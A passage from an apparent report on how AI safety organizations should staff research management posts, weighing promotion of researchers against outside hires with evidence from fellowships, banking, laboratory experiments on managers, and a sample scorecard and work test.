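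Uplift may also differ for employed researchers. Many fellows are new to the field and have only weeks to produce something, so they may need more help with planning than staff do. One experienced researcher in the winter cohort didn't need a manager to stay on track and thought the meetings were mostly not a good use of time. But a line manager has more authority than a fellowship research manager, and so can do more good or more harm. If a bad manager makes their direct reports less productive, *u* is negative and promotion can't make up for the research time the new manager gives up.

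The rule leaves out benefits to people other than the manager's reports. Mentors in the winter cohort said research managers helped them accomplish 12% more on average. A founder who hands over weekly meetings and planning to a new manager might gain as much. If the founder's research is worth four times a typical report's, a 12% gain adds 0.48 of a typical report's research, almost half as much as an 18% uplift for six reports.

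Adding up everyone's output is also a simplification. A member of the MATS team, discussing the summer 2023 programme, thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows produced most of its impact. Suppose one of a manager's six reports has an output of 5 and the others 0.2 each. An 18% uplift to the strongest report adds 0.9, while the same uplift to all five others adds only 0.18 in total. A manager who divides their time equally may therefore achieve much less than one who notices that the strongest researcher is stuck. For the same reason, an employer should be very reluctant to promote the strongest researcher into a post that leaves little time for research.

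Since *u* is so uncertain, an employer should try the rule with 5%, 10% and 18%. If promotion is worthwhile at 5%, the case for it is strong. If it is worthwhile only at 18%, the employer is relying on the most favourable of MATS's averages and would do better to try the candidate as a manager before making the move permanent.

### Doing research with AI agents

AI agents can now write code and run experiments while a manager is in meetings, so a manager's research output may fall by less than their research hours do. But agents also increase what the same person could achieve by doing research full-time.

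In MATS's interviews, some teams at leading AI companies said that their way of working had completely changed in three years. Senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, because they noticed when an agent's code was badly designed, while junior engineers often accepted it. The organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

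These changes could strengthen or weaken the case for promotion. A candidate whose research is worth twice a typical report's (*k* = 2), and who would lose half of it by managing, gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1. That is slightly less than the 1.08 gained from an 18% uplift across six reports. If agents reduce the share lost to 30% and help everyone equally, the loss falls to 0.6 and promotion looks much better. But if agents also help the senior researcher more than the reports, raising *k* to 4, the loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which exceeds the gain from promotion.

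No research manager in AI safety seems to have published a detailed account of using AI agents to keep up their own research. The nearest evidence is an experiment in which experts had to do research without touching the code, though they didn't manage anyone. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 experts problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while an AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. The experts had up to 40 hours on a powerful AI chip. Language models attempted the same eight tasks under the same conditions, including the same coding agent.

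Even when experts were given the code, the research took too long to fit between meetings. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, so the average attempt took at most about 77 hours. A manager with 20 hours a week for research could need nearly four weeks for one such problem.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, designed experiments more efficiently than the experts. At $282 per attempt, it needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score. By this measure, models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If a manager's own research consists mostly of improving results on well-defined problems, an agent may soon do nearly all of it cheaply. The organization would then lose little by promoting that person, whatever their past record suggests about *k*.

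Other parts of research are harder to hand over. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and made the results easy to check, so they did not test whether a model can find a problem worth solving. They also found that models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated a run to measure this variation. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could have been chance.

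A manager who sets the research direction still uses both of these skills, and agents can do much of the work the manager gives up. The skills go largely unused if the job is mostly planning and appraisals, and agents make that a greater loss.

Agents may also change how much of a manager's time each direct report takes. A researcher who used to finish one experiment a week may now finish five, and somebody has to decide what to do after each one. Holmes's figure of an hour and a half per fellow dates from 2025, so an employer should ask its current managers to record their hours for a few weeks before relying on that figure.

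## Hiring an experienced manager from outside

An outside hire doesn't take anyone away from research, but the new manager may expect a higher salary, needs time to learn the job, and may leave before learning it. Nobody seems to have measured these drawbacks in AI safety, but there is good evidence from banking.

### What outside hires cost

*Paying More to Get Less* (Bidwell, 2011) compared promoted workers with outside hires in the American investment banking arm of a financial company. It used personnel records for 5,260 workers between 2003 and 2009, including traders, analysts, lawyers and IT staff. Bidwell controlled for rank, type of work and part of the bank in order to compare people in similar jobs.

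Outside hires started on about 18% more in combined salary and bonus than promoted workers. With the same pay gap, an employer that would pay a promoted researcher $150,000 would have to offer an outsider about $177,000. Yet the bank's managers rated promoted workers higher for the first two years. After that, the two groups did about equally well. Individual outside hires improved during this time, so the ratings gap did not close just because the weakest ones left.

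The bank also dismissed or laid off outside hires at a 61% higher rate than promoted workers, and outside hires resigned at a 21% higher rate. Those who stayed got their next promotion sooner.

Part of Bidwell's explanation is that newcomers don't know the colleagues, tools and informal routines that make someone effective at a particular firm. The bank also knew less about outsiders than about its own staff, so it looked for qualifications it could check. Its outside hires had more education and experience than the people it promoted, which other employers also pay for. Outside candidates know less about the job than existing staff do, and may want extra money for the risk that it won't suit them.

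Outside hires were much more likely than promoted workers to be rated below the median, but only slightly less likely to get the top rating. An employer that is good at avoiding poor hires should therefore lose less than average by recruiting outside.

These results also affect the break-even rule, because a promoted researcher's advantage as a manager may fade while the loss of their research continues. Suppose a promoted researcher gives each of six reports an 18% uplift, and an outside hire gives each of them 12% for two years and 18% after that. Compared with hiring from outside, promotion then adds 0.36 of a typical report's output each year for two years and nothing afterwards, which averages 0.18 a year over four years. If managing takes half the promoted researcher's time, promotion leads to more total output over those four years only if that person's full-time research output is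 less than 36% of a typical report's. But an outside hire who leaves after a year never reaches the 18% uplift, and the employer has to start looking again.

### How far the banking results apply

The study relies on personnel records, and the bank did not choose between promotion and outside hiring at random. It may have hired outsiders into groups that were already struggling. Bidwell allowed for staff turnover and recruitment in each group, but had no natural experiment to rule this out. The figures for departures cover 2006 to 2009, which includes a financial crisis. Ratings can also be unfair to newcomers, though the gap in ratings was slightly larger among traders and salespeople, whose results are easy to measure. Bidwell also found that outside hires had higher pay and lower ratings at a second investment bank and a publishing company.

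A bigger difficulty is that most promotions at the bank continued the person's old job, with responsibilities that grew gradually, while a researcher who becomes a manager starts doing something quite different. People the bank promoted and moved to another unit in the same year did little better than outside hires. But such moves made up only 3% of the observations, and a promoted researcher usually stays with the same colleagues. The early advantage of promotion is therefore probably smaller in AI safety than at the bank, but it may not disappear.

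The bank, however, expected outside hires to have relevant experience. A manager who comes to AI safety from finance or a university has to learn a new field as well as how a new employer works, and could take longer than two years to catch up.

The pay gap between outside hires and promoted employees may not exist at AI safety organizations. Many of them publish a salary range that applies to every candidate, and some outside hires accept less than they earned before because they care about the work.

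### Technology companies

Product managers in technology companies find out what users need and decide with engineers what to build. They usually have no authority over the engineers, so they rely on persuasion. A fellowship research manager is in much the same position, because neither the fellows nor their mentors have to do what the manager suggests. Engineering managers appraise, recruit and sometimes dismiss their direct reports, which prepares them better for line management.

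Cameron Holmes studied aerospace engineering at Bristol, did not find a job in Britain's small space industry, and went to work in financial technology in London. For ten years he built benchmarking and analytics software for capital markets. He worked at companies owned by Aon and S&P Global, became a director of product management, and led a team of product managers.

Holmes took about 18 months to move into AI safety while working full-time and raising two young daughters. He took an evening course in AI alignment, did a technical project for it, and went to conferences. He sent ten applications and got no interviews. Shortly before leaving finance, he helped run an internship programme, which turned out to resemble the work at MATS. When MATS hired him in January 2025, he was new to working in the field but had followed it for years, so his success is weak evidence of how a manager with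 no context would do.

Much of what he did at MATS would be familiar to a software team. According to *About my Job*, he organized internal projects in London as "sprints", short periods of planned work with daily meetings and a review at the end. He also ran a weekly session in which research managers discussed difficult situations involving fellows without naming them. He had managed product managers before, so he already knew how to help people who were responsible for helping others.

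A manager's experience of judging progress is harder to apply to research. A manager from the technology industry may be used to treating a plan completed on time as a success. But a research project that ends after three weeks because the researcher has shown that the idea can't work is a better result than one that finishes on time and from which nobody learns anything. A manager who counts completed projects will miss this. One participant in the 2026 interviews about generalists, who was used to measuring revenue and product performance, found no equivalent measures at an AI safety organization and had to help develop them.

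Managers from large companies may also have to do work they used to leave to other departments. Holmes set up a catering system, planned events and drafted internal policies. 80,000 Hours warns that senior hires at small organizations sometimes have to do administrative tasks. It particularly values people who have helped an organization grow from a handful of staff to 30 or more, or from 30 to over 100. Someone who has managed 50 engineers at a company of 20,000 may know less about the problems of a growing nonprofit than a startup's tenth employee.

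The pay difference is likely to be largest for people from technology and finance. Holmes took a substantial pay cut after he and his wife worked out the minimum income their family needed. He ruled out short-term and grant-funded jobs because they were not secure enough, so an employer that can't match a candidate's salary may still attract them with a permanent contract. Advisers at 80,000 Hours sometimes describe taking a pay cut like this as an "impact sabbatical", in which a person earns less for a few years and then returns to the private sector. But someone who plans to leave after two years may go just as they finish learning the job. AI companies are an exception on pay, since Anthropic's salaries could match what many experienced engineering managers earn.

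When Holmes left finance, he would have been a much weaker candidate for the post he later took on AISI's alignment team. At MATS, he could learn about the research while mentors remained responsible for it. Although this is only one case, it suggests that a job at a fellowship program can be a good first job for an outsider who wants to become a line manager.

### Universities

Academics who have led a research group differ from people who have a doctorate and decided they would rather help other researchers.

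A former group leader has chosen research problems, recruited and supervised students, raised money and helped write papers. Most of this experience is useful to a line manager who sets the research direction. Research taste may carry over less well than it appears to. The study that found a benefit from highly cited heads of economics departments looked at economists leading other economists, so it gives little reason to think that a distinguished chemist would choose good AI safety projects. Machine learning is much closer to AI safety, so a former group leader from that field would have less to learn.

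Group leaders may have to give up habits that worked well at a university. Their students usually work on the leader's own agenda and depend on the leader for a degree and a reference. In a fellowship, a research manager who tries to take over choosing the research question will annoy both the mentor and the fellow. A fellowship also leaves less time to recover from a bad start, since a GovAI fellow has ten weeks to carry out a project and a doctoral student has several years.

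Someone who has run a group may still not have learned to manage. In 2018, the journal Nature surveyed about 3,200 scientists, including 655 heads of laboratories. Two-thirds of the heads had received no training in managing people or running a laboratory within the past year, according to MIT Professional Education's *Values-Based Leadership*. That figure would include any heads whose training was more than a year old. A report by the American public radio station CAI gives the figure without the time limit. Monya Baker, an editor at Nature, told the station that among those who had received training, people who found it useful outnumbered the others by five to one.

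Laboratory heads were also more satisfied with their own management than their staff were. About 90% of the heads said they kept up with their group's experiments and regularly reviewed the work. But one in five junior respondents described their laboratory with words such as "tense" or "toxic", and more than 40% of those who did not run a laboratory thought theirs would do better science if its head had more training in mentoring and management. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and MIT Professional Education has an interest in the subject because MIT runs a leadership workshop for academics. Even so, a former group leader's own opinion of their management is weak evidence of how well they managed.

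*Profiling leadership*, a much smaller survey in the biological sciences, found even less training. Of the research group leaders who answered, 31 (about 94%) had received no formal training to help them lead their group. Yet about 38% of all participants said they had received some kind of leadership training. Both results can be right if most of that training had little to do with running a research group, but the sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much.

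There seems to be no public account of a former head of an academic group becoming a research manager in AI safety. There are better examples of people who left research for management.

Daniel Filan became convinced as an undergraduate that research could reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, and did a doctorate in AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. Filan decided against a research career but had enjoyed being around researchers and talking about their work, and looked for a job that mostly involved doing that. At MATS, Filan supports fellows, has helped run mentor selection, and co-authored one fellow's paper. Filan also makes a podcast about AI risk research.

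Jeffrey Heninger, the former fusion researcher, first moved to AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, to research the history of technology. Heninger describes a research manager as somewhere between a researcher and a tutor.

Both knew the field before they joined MATS, so neither was strictly an outside hire. They brought research experience from academia, and Heninger also brought teaching experience. A recent graduate in another subject would have the same strengths but would still need context on the field. Such graduates may never have reviewed anyone's performance or dealt with a colleague who isn't doing their job, so they are more plausible candidates for a fellowship than for a line manager's job. They may also have to resist solving a fellow's problem themselves, since the fellow learns little from watching someone else debug an experiment.

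Academics will often earn more if they move. GovAI's fellowship post pays more than most British lecturers earn, and MATS's salary range in Berkeley is well above typical postdoctoral pay. A professor at a wealthy American university might earn less and would give up tenure, so employers will probably find it easier to attract early-career academics than those who have run a group for 20 years.

### Other research nonprofits

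A research manager at a health institute or a climate think tank has probably coordinated several studies at once, arranged reviews of draft reports and explained delays to a funder. An AI safety nonprofit needs similar experience. The manager is also used to working for a cause with a small staff and without profits as a measure of success.

The evidence that employers value nonprofit experience comes from operations. In the 2026 interviews about generalists, the participant who had done the most hiring said it was the strongest sign that someone would do well in an operations post, ahead of AI safety experience and general professional experience, because nonprofits have their own legal obligations and depend on funding cycles. Those reasons apply only partly to research managers. Knowing how funders think is useful for writing grant applications, but it doesn't help a manager notice that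 an experiment is uninformative.

Managers from other nonprofits have to learn the technical subject and its context, and they may find the way people argue unfamiliar. AI safety organizations often expect staff to give probabilities for their beliefs, explain their reasoning openly and compare projects by how much good each would do for its cost. Even managers who care deeply about the risks can find this uncomfortable. Some will also have to get used to changing plans quickly. A think tank may agree its work with a funder two years in advance, but in AI safety a new model can make a research question pointless within months.

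Salaries are less likely to be an obstacle than they are for people from technology companies. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety organizations often pay well by nonprofit standards, so many candidates would earn at least as much as they do now.

There is no well-documented case of a research manager who came from an unrelated research nonprofit, but one experienced nonprofit leader has described looking for work in the field. In 2023 Jim Chapman was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant and nonprofit professional with 30 years of leadership experience, and had last applied for a job in 1994. By the end of 2024, Chapman had spent about 740 hours, or more than 18 weeks of full-time work, on courses, conferences, meetings with around 140 people and 21 job applications. At eight hours a week, this would take almost two years. Chapman was looking for work on existential risks in general,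 not specifically for a research management post, but managers from outside the field may face a similar search.

### Why employers want context

Managers sometimes have to make decisions when an organization's leaders aren't available, and the right decision may depend on beliefs that few other employers hold. According to 80,000 Hours, this is one reason hiring managers want senior staff who understand why the organization makes its decisions. For example, suppose a nonprofit has enough money for two years and its founder thinks AI could become extremely dangerous within three. A manager from an ordinary charity might protect the reserves, while the founder might want to spend most of them on a project that can finish soon.

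The argument is strongest for line managers who choose projects or control a budget. It is weaker for research managers at fellowships where mentors decide what to study, although these managers still have to advise fellows on their next jobs, which is hard without knowing the field.

Employers also want people who will enjoy the work and share their colleagues' sense of purpose. That is a good reason to look for commitment to the mission, but candidates can care about the risks before they know which organizations work on them.

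Training is the most practical concern. Much of what experienced people in the field know is not written down, and many staff are too busy to teach it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers said they struggled to find people who cared deeply about the risks and could lead work independently from the start. Some organizations teach newcomers through reading groups, conferences and mentoring by other staff.

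An employer can compare the time it takes to teach a new manager with the time lost while the post is empty. If a senior researcher spends four hours a week with a new manager for three months, that takes about 52 hours. A founder who manages six people while the post is empty, at 21 hours a week, spends more than that in three weeks. Leaving the post empty for months to find somebody with more context is therefore wasteful, unless a manager with less context would need far more help than this or would make serious mistakes while learning. A commenter on the 2026 interviews who had worked in regulated financial and professional services said that firms there largely accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about empty posts. AI safety organizations are smaller, so a bad manager could do proportionally more damage, but they also have fewer people to cover a vacancy.

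How much context a manager needs depends on the employer as well as the post. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a detailed view of the dangers of AI that affects everything it does. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, works on many subjects and has much less of a shared view. An experienced manager who is new to the field will probably find it easier to join an organization like CSET.

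### Why experienced managers get rejected

Organizations often reject experienced applicants after the first form or interview, even for jobs that seem to match their background. 80,000 Hours attributes many of these rejections to applicants not showing that they understand the organization's priorities or the field in general. Employers rarely explain this. One highly skilled professional could not understand why a large funder had rejected them in the first round for a chief of staff job, but said they understood why after meeting people in the field at a conference.

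Managers with children and demanding jobs have little time to learn about AI safety. A 25-year-old who has taken a long course and spent their evenings reading online discussions will often give better answers about it, even if they have never managed anyone.

Experienced managers may also be used to finding jobs in ways that don't work in AI safety. Someone who had worked with many good senior managers wrote in a forum post that recruiters or former colleagues usually approach them about new jobs. They are willing to take tests and sit through long interviews once they have a serious chance, but they don't join a queue of 200 applicants. They are also used to starting jobs in unfamiliar areas and learning quickly. In AI safety, they have no network to recommend them, so they have to apply and complete long forms before anyone has shown much interest. One senior professional went through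 eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

An employer could reach more of these people by contacting them directly. A half-hour conversation about the organization's work, before any form or test, would give a busy candidate a reason to spend time on the rest of the hiring process.

Employers sometimes reject candidates because they mistake a lack of context, such as not knowing the field's vocabulary, for a lack of commitment. A hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group said that candidates there have to understand that AI could develop very fast and take the risk seriously, but they don't have to know "takeoff speed", the field's term for this idea. An employer can test for this kind of understanding by explaining an unfamiliar concept in plain words and asking the candidate what it would change about a decision.

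Employers can also misread experience from other fields. Several people told a public health professional with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees were too rigid for work on AI. The professional pointed out that public health staff often have to act on new problems with very little information. Age may also count against candidates. One writer on hiring in the field expected employers to prefer a less experienced person who already shared their views over an older one who might argue about which risks matter most. A 50-year-old reader had not encountered this prejudice and found that people listened to new ideas. These accounts are too few to show how common the problem is, but an employer that wants experience should check whether its interviewers are rating candidates lower because of it.

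Applicants can improve their chances without spending hundreds of hours preparing, by reading the employer's recent work and explaining in the application what they think the employer is trying to achieve, which of its assumptions they doubt, and how their experience would help. This is more persuasive than a list of books. 80,000 Hours advises people with relevant experience to apply while they are still learning, because tests and interviews also teach them about the organizations.

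### Hiring a manager who doesn't know the field

One senior professional in the 2026 interviews had no AI safety experience but was effective within weeks in a role dealing with outside institutions. This is the best evidence that an outsider can succeed without such experience. But a research manager also has to understand the research, so a similar hire might take much longer to become useful.

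Promoting a newcomer may be a problem even if they can do the first job well. The commenter who doubted that people could learn the context in weeks also doubted that an employer could safely promote a manager who doesn't understand the field's strategy. The commenter thought that an accountant might be happy to stay in a limited job, but that keeping other staff in one could be awkward. Another organization might also see the first job on the person's résumé and hire them for a post that requires more understanding of the field than they have.

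This is a serious objection in organizations that are growing fast. Holmes was managing other research managers within about a year of joining MATS, and a nonprofit that doubles in size may offer its first outside manager a place on the leadership team before anyone has considered whether they are ready. Refusing to promote them could be just as damaging. At the bank Bidwell studied, outside hires who stayed rose faster than promoted workers did, so experienced people may well expect to move up. They may leave if a younger, less experienced colleague makes all the important decisions.

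But the objection depends on the manager's understanding staying much as it was on the first day. A manager who spends a year discussing projects with researchers has many chances to improve it, and the employer can see whether they do. It could start an outside hire in a post where others choose the research, and agree with the new manager on what they would have to show before taking on strategic decisions. For example, the manager might draft the team's priorities for the next six months and defend them to the research lead. An explicit agreement is fairer than an unspoken limit, and it gives the manager a reason to learn.

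Candidates should ask about promotion before they accept. If the employer wants someone who will only ever run meetings and keep projects on schedule, an experienced manager may decide the job isn't worth the lower salary. If the employer hopes the manager will eventually help lead the organization, the candidate should ask who will teach them the context and how many hours a week that person has for it.

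## Testing candidates before appointing them

An employer has usually seen its own researchers do research but seldom seen them manage anyone, while outside candidates have managed people but seldom researchers. The selection process has to test for what each candidate hasn't yet shown, and the employer can compare them fairly only if both take the same tests.

### Writing the criteria

Employers disagree about what to look for first. In the 2026 interviews about generalists, some participants put mission commitment first, because a new hire can pick up context on the job but an employer can do little about someone who doesn't care about the risks. Others put professional skill first. They thought anyone who applies at these salaries has already shown some commitment, and that employers who probe further lose good people. Nobody seems to have tested which group makes better appointments.

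An employer can avoid much of this argument by scoring knowledge of the field, mission commitment and management skill separately. With a single score for "fit", the employer can't distinguish a candidate who has never heard of interpretability from one who thinks the risks of AI are exaggerated.

Scoring the criteria separately also lets the employer treat them differently. Candidates usually need only a minimum level of context and commitment, since the most committed candidate is not necessarily the best manager. More management skill, by contrast, is always useful. Research judgement needs its own score, with a minimum that depends on how much expertise the post requires.

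The criteria should specify the background needed for the job. For its London fellowship, GovAI prefers research experience but does not require it. In *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, GovAI asks for broad familiarity with American policy and prefers candidates with a network in Washington, which usually takes at least a year to build. A candidate could know the arguments about AI risk well and still lack this background.

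Criteria also have to describe something an assessor can see. AISI wanted its alignment manager to have "well thought-out views on management philosophy and style", which two interviewers could easily score differently. A criterion such as "gives specific criticism of a plan and agrees the next step with the researcher" is easier to score because interviewers can watch a candidate do it.

MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) describes a recruiter who designs the questions, scoring guides and work tests, while other staff judge technical skill and commitment to the mission. MATS wanted to fill more than 40 posts in a year, so it could justify a specialist. A nonprofit with eight staff can get some of the same benefit by giving each criterion to a different assessor, who scores it before hearing the others' views. The psychology paper *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions*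 cites field studies that favour this kind of structured process over experience and gut feeling.

### Finding candidates

Nearly all participants in the interviews about generalists said they hired mostly through personal connections. Referrals come from trusted colleagues who have seen the candidate work, so they miss most outside managers, whose colleagues all work in other fields. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) offers $5,000 to anyone who refers a candidate it hires. A reward like this may produce more referrals, but they will come from the same network unless people outside it hear about the offer.

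Open hiring rounds can reach people the organization doesn't already know, but some participants complained that their rounds attracted few applicants, or applicants who lacked context. Open rounds also miss experienced managers who expect an employer to approach them, and researchers who have never thought of themselves as managers.

Headhunting can reach both of these groups. AISI expected its alignment manager to seek out specific people, often world-leading experts, and get them excited about the job. One foundation reported that encouraging particular people to apply had been crucial in one of its hiring rounds. But headhunting takes a lot of staff time and misses anyone the employer doesn't think of. To find an outside manager, an employer could ask engineering directors and heads of department which managers' staff tend to improve fastest, which would turn up different people from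 a search for impressive job titles.

Recruitment channels work better together. An employer can advertise openly, invite people it has found to apply, and give everyone the same tests, so that a referral gets someone noticed but doesn't raise their score. It should also keep a list of candidates who came close to being hired. One research manager received an offer three months after their application seemed to have failed.

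### The first screen

A CV shows little about why somebody wants to work on AI safety. Google DeepMind's safety team therefore asks applicants to write one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want to join, both in simple, blunt language. An outsider can write both without knowing anybody in the field.

CBAI follows the written application with a 15-minute call from the team manager, then a paid test. GovAI goes straight from the application to a paid test. Calling 60 applicants for 15 minutes each takes 15 hours. Paying all 60 for a two-hour test at $50 an hour would cost $6,000, and someone would still have to mark the answers. A call is cheaper, but it favours people who talk well about themselves. The caller should reject only candidates who clearly miss a minimum requirement, and the organization should rank the rest by their test results.

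### What interviews and tests can show

Psychologists judge a selection method by how closely its scores correlate with later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 2021 Sackett and colleagues revised the standard estimates, mostly downwards. *New study providing updated validity estimates*, a consultancy's summary, gives their figures as 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for tests of general mental ability.

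These numbers are easier to interpret as the chance of picking the better of two candidates. If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve and their correlation is *r*, the candidate with the higher score turns out to be the better performer with probability:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

For a structured interview this is about 64%, and for a work sample about 61%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Using both methods would raise the figure to about 68% if their scores were unrelated, but the same people probably do well on both, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. Even a careful employer will therefore make mistakes quite often, which is a reason to combine several methods and agree on a review after a few months.

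The estimates for structured interviews also varied about twice as much as those for work samples (a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.09), so a good interview may predict performance much better than a work sample, and a poor one may predict it less well. These figures come from many kinds of jobs, and nobody seems to have produced any for research managers.

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, which the employer bases on an analysis of the job. Some questions ask what the candidate would do in an imagined situation, and others ask what they did in a real one. According to *The Effect of a Dilemma*, a paper on interviewing, a review by Culbertson and colleagues found a correlation with performance of 0.23 for imagined situations and 0.18 for past behaviour. Both are well below Sackett's figure, perhaps because researchers correct such estimates in different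 ways. But the comparison is useful when one candidate has never managed anyone, because that person can still answer questions about imagined situations, which seem to predict performance at least as well.

A work test for a research manager should resemble an ordinary week in the job. CBAI may ask candidates to comment on a research proposal or suggest a change to the programme in response to feedback, and can discuss their answers in a later interview. That discussion has become more important because AI models can now write competent answers to most written tasks, and a candidate who relied on one will struggle to explain why they prioritised one problem over another. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety strategist work test public details* shows that BlueDot publishes the background to a paid test in advance but reveals the task only when the candidate starts the timer. Newcomers can read up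 beforehand, so the test depends less on prior knowledge of the field.

People interviewed about generalists came close to agreeing on work tests, at least for operations roles. However, some early evidence from the same project suggests that the tests don't always match the job.

### An experiment on choosing managers

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, assigned managers to teams at random, which avoided the main weakness of the workplace studies. They ran their experiment on 555 students in a University of Essex laboratory. Each team had one manager and two workers, and every manager led four teams.

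Each team spent eight minutes on numerical, spatial and analytical problems. A team's score was its lowest result of the three, so strong results on two kinds of problem couldn't make up for a weak one on the third. The manager decided who worked on what, and could see how well each person had done on similar problems when working alone. The manager's screen showed the team's score but not which kind of problem was holding it down, so the manager had to ask.

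Weidmann and colleagues then predicted each team's score from its members' individual skills:

team score = *a* × manager's skill + *b* × workers' skill + remainder

A manager's contribution is the average remainder across the four teams. If the remainder is consistently positive, the manager gets more out of people than you would expect from their individual results.

A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations (p = 0.03), enough to move an average team to about the 59th percentile. When Weidmann and colleagues also counted the manager's own problem-solving, the effect was 0.28, about the same as that of an equally large difference in workers' skill. *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, an earlier version of the paper, estimated that good managers had roughly twice the impact of good workers, but that figure is out of date.

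Before the teams met, the students rated how much they wanted to be the manager. In about half the sessions, the students who wanted the job most got it, and in the others a lottery decided. Teams with keen managers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, or about 0.1 lower after adjusting for the teams' abilities. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it doesn't support the idea that people who want to manage are better at it. Keen people also overrated their own performance more, and the keen managers who described themselves as outgoing and politically skilled tended to do worse.

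An AI safety organization needs a research manager who is willing to do the job, but it should not rate candidates higher for being enthusiastic. It should also test researchers who haven't volunteered but would accept if asked.

Among the managers chosen by lottery, success was predicted by fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (correlation 0.22), and economic decision-making, the ability to allocate limited resources well (0.23). By the formula above, the manager who scored higher on the decision-making test would be the better of two about 57% of the time. Age, gender and skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes did not reliably predict success. Weidmann and colleagues estimated that choosing the top third on decision-making would produce managers 0.7 standard deviations better than choosing the people who most wanted the job, but this figure is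 rough because it is based on only about 30 high scorers.

In the same study, when time ran out, 13.3% of teams with an average manager had somebody working on problems that could no longer raise the score, compared with 7.1% of teams whose manager was one standard deviation better. Good managers also got their workers to solve problems faster, and both this and avoiding wasted work mattered more than giving people the right tasks at the start.

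Two follow-up studies support the laboratory results. Of the students who had been managers, 73 had usable job histories on LinkedIn. They had received an average of 0.25 promotions a year, and those who did one standard deviation better in the laboratory had received 0.16 more. Promotions are weak evidence of good management, though, as the study of sales workers showed. At a South American grocery chain, managers' decision-making scores predicted how much they raised their stores' sales, but their fluid intelligence did not.

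The experiment's teams were very unlike research teams. They lasted about 15 minutes, and Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test long-term relationships or settling conflicts. Its puzzles had right answers, while a research manager often has to decide whether a question is worth answering. Researchers have also already passed several selection rounds that favour intelligence, so an intelligence test would probably separate them less well than it separated students. The decision-making test is easy to add because it takes only about 15 minutes, but the experiment is more useful as a guide to designing a work test. That test should require candidates to find out where a team is stuck, move people to the problem and keep them motivated.

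### A scorecard and work test for a manager of six

Suppose an employer needs a line manager for six researchers, and a research lead will set the team's direction. The two finalists are a strong researcher from the team, who has supervised one intern, and a software company's engineering manager, who has eight years' experience.

The test is paid and takes two hours. Both candidates receive half-page updates from six researchers and a page explaining the technical terms. The researchers are fictional, so the internal candidate gains nothing from knowing the real team. One researcher plans an uninformative experiment. Another has just moved a deadline for the third time. Two want the same computing time next week. The fifth, who normally writes at length, has sent two cheerful lines. The sixth is doing well and needs nothing.

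Candidates have an hour to decide whom to speak to first, what to ask and what to change. They then spend half an hour writing feedback on the flawed experiment. In the last half-hour, they talk to the fifth researcher. A staff member plays this role and admits that the project is failing only if the candidate asks a direct question and waits for the answer.

Assessors score each criterion from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the person could do this part of the job with ordinary support.

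| Criterion | Main evidence | Weight | Minimum | Researcher | Outside manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management skill | Priorities, conversation, references | 40% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Research judgement | Feedback on the experiment | 30% | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Mission commitment | Interview about reasons for applying | 20% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Context | Discussion of one of the team's papers | 10% | 2 | 5 | 2 |
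| Weighted total | | | | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The researcher immediately saw what was wrong with the experiment and designed a better one, but left its original designer with nothing to decide. In the conversation, the researcher talked for most of the half-hour and never learned that the project was failing. The outside manager spoke to the fifth researcher first and learned this within ten minutes. When discussing the experiment, the outside manager asked the right question, which was what result would prove the idea wrong, but could not have judged a technical answer.

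The totals are almost identical, and two assessors could easily differ by more than 0.1. The minimums are more informative because the outside manager meets all four, two of them only just, while the researcher falls short on management. The employer should appoint the outside manager if the research lead has time to check technical judgements. It should also tell the researcher exactly what went wrong, because somebody who has supervised only one intern may improve quickly with practice.

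If the manager also had to set the research direction, the employer might give research judgement a weight of 50% and a minimum of 4, and reduce the weight of management skill to 20%. The researcher would then score 4.4 and the outside manager 3.5. But the researcher would still fall below the minimum for management skill, and the outside manager would now fall below the minimum for research judgement, so the employer would have to keep looking or divide the job. The employer should set the weights and minimums before anybody takes the test, because afterwards it is tempting to choose ones that favour a popular colleague.

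### References and work trials

The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 trusted direct experience of working with a candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Without it, they relied on a strong endorsement from somebody whose standards they knew. They found ordinary academic references of little use because every professor praises their students. They wanted mentors to complete a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence.

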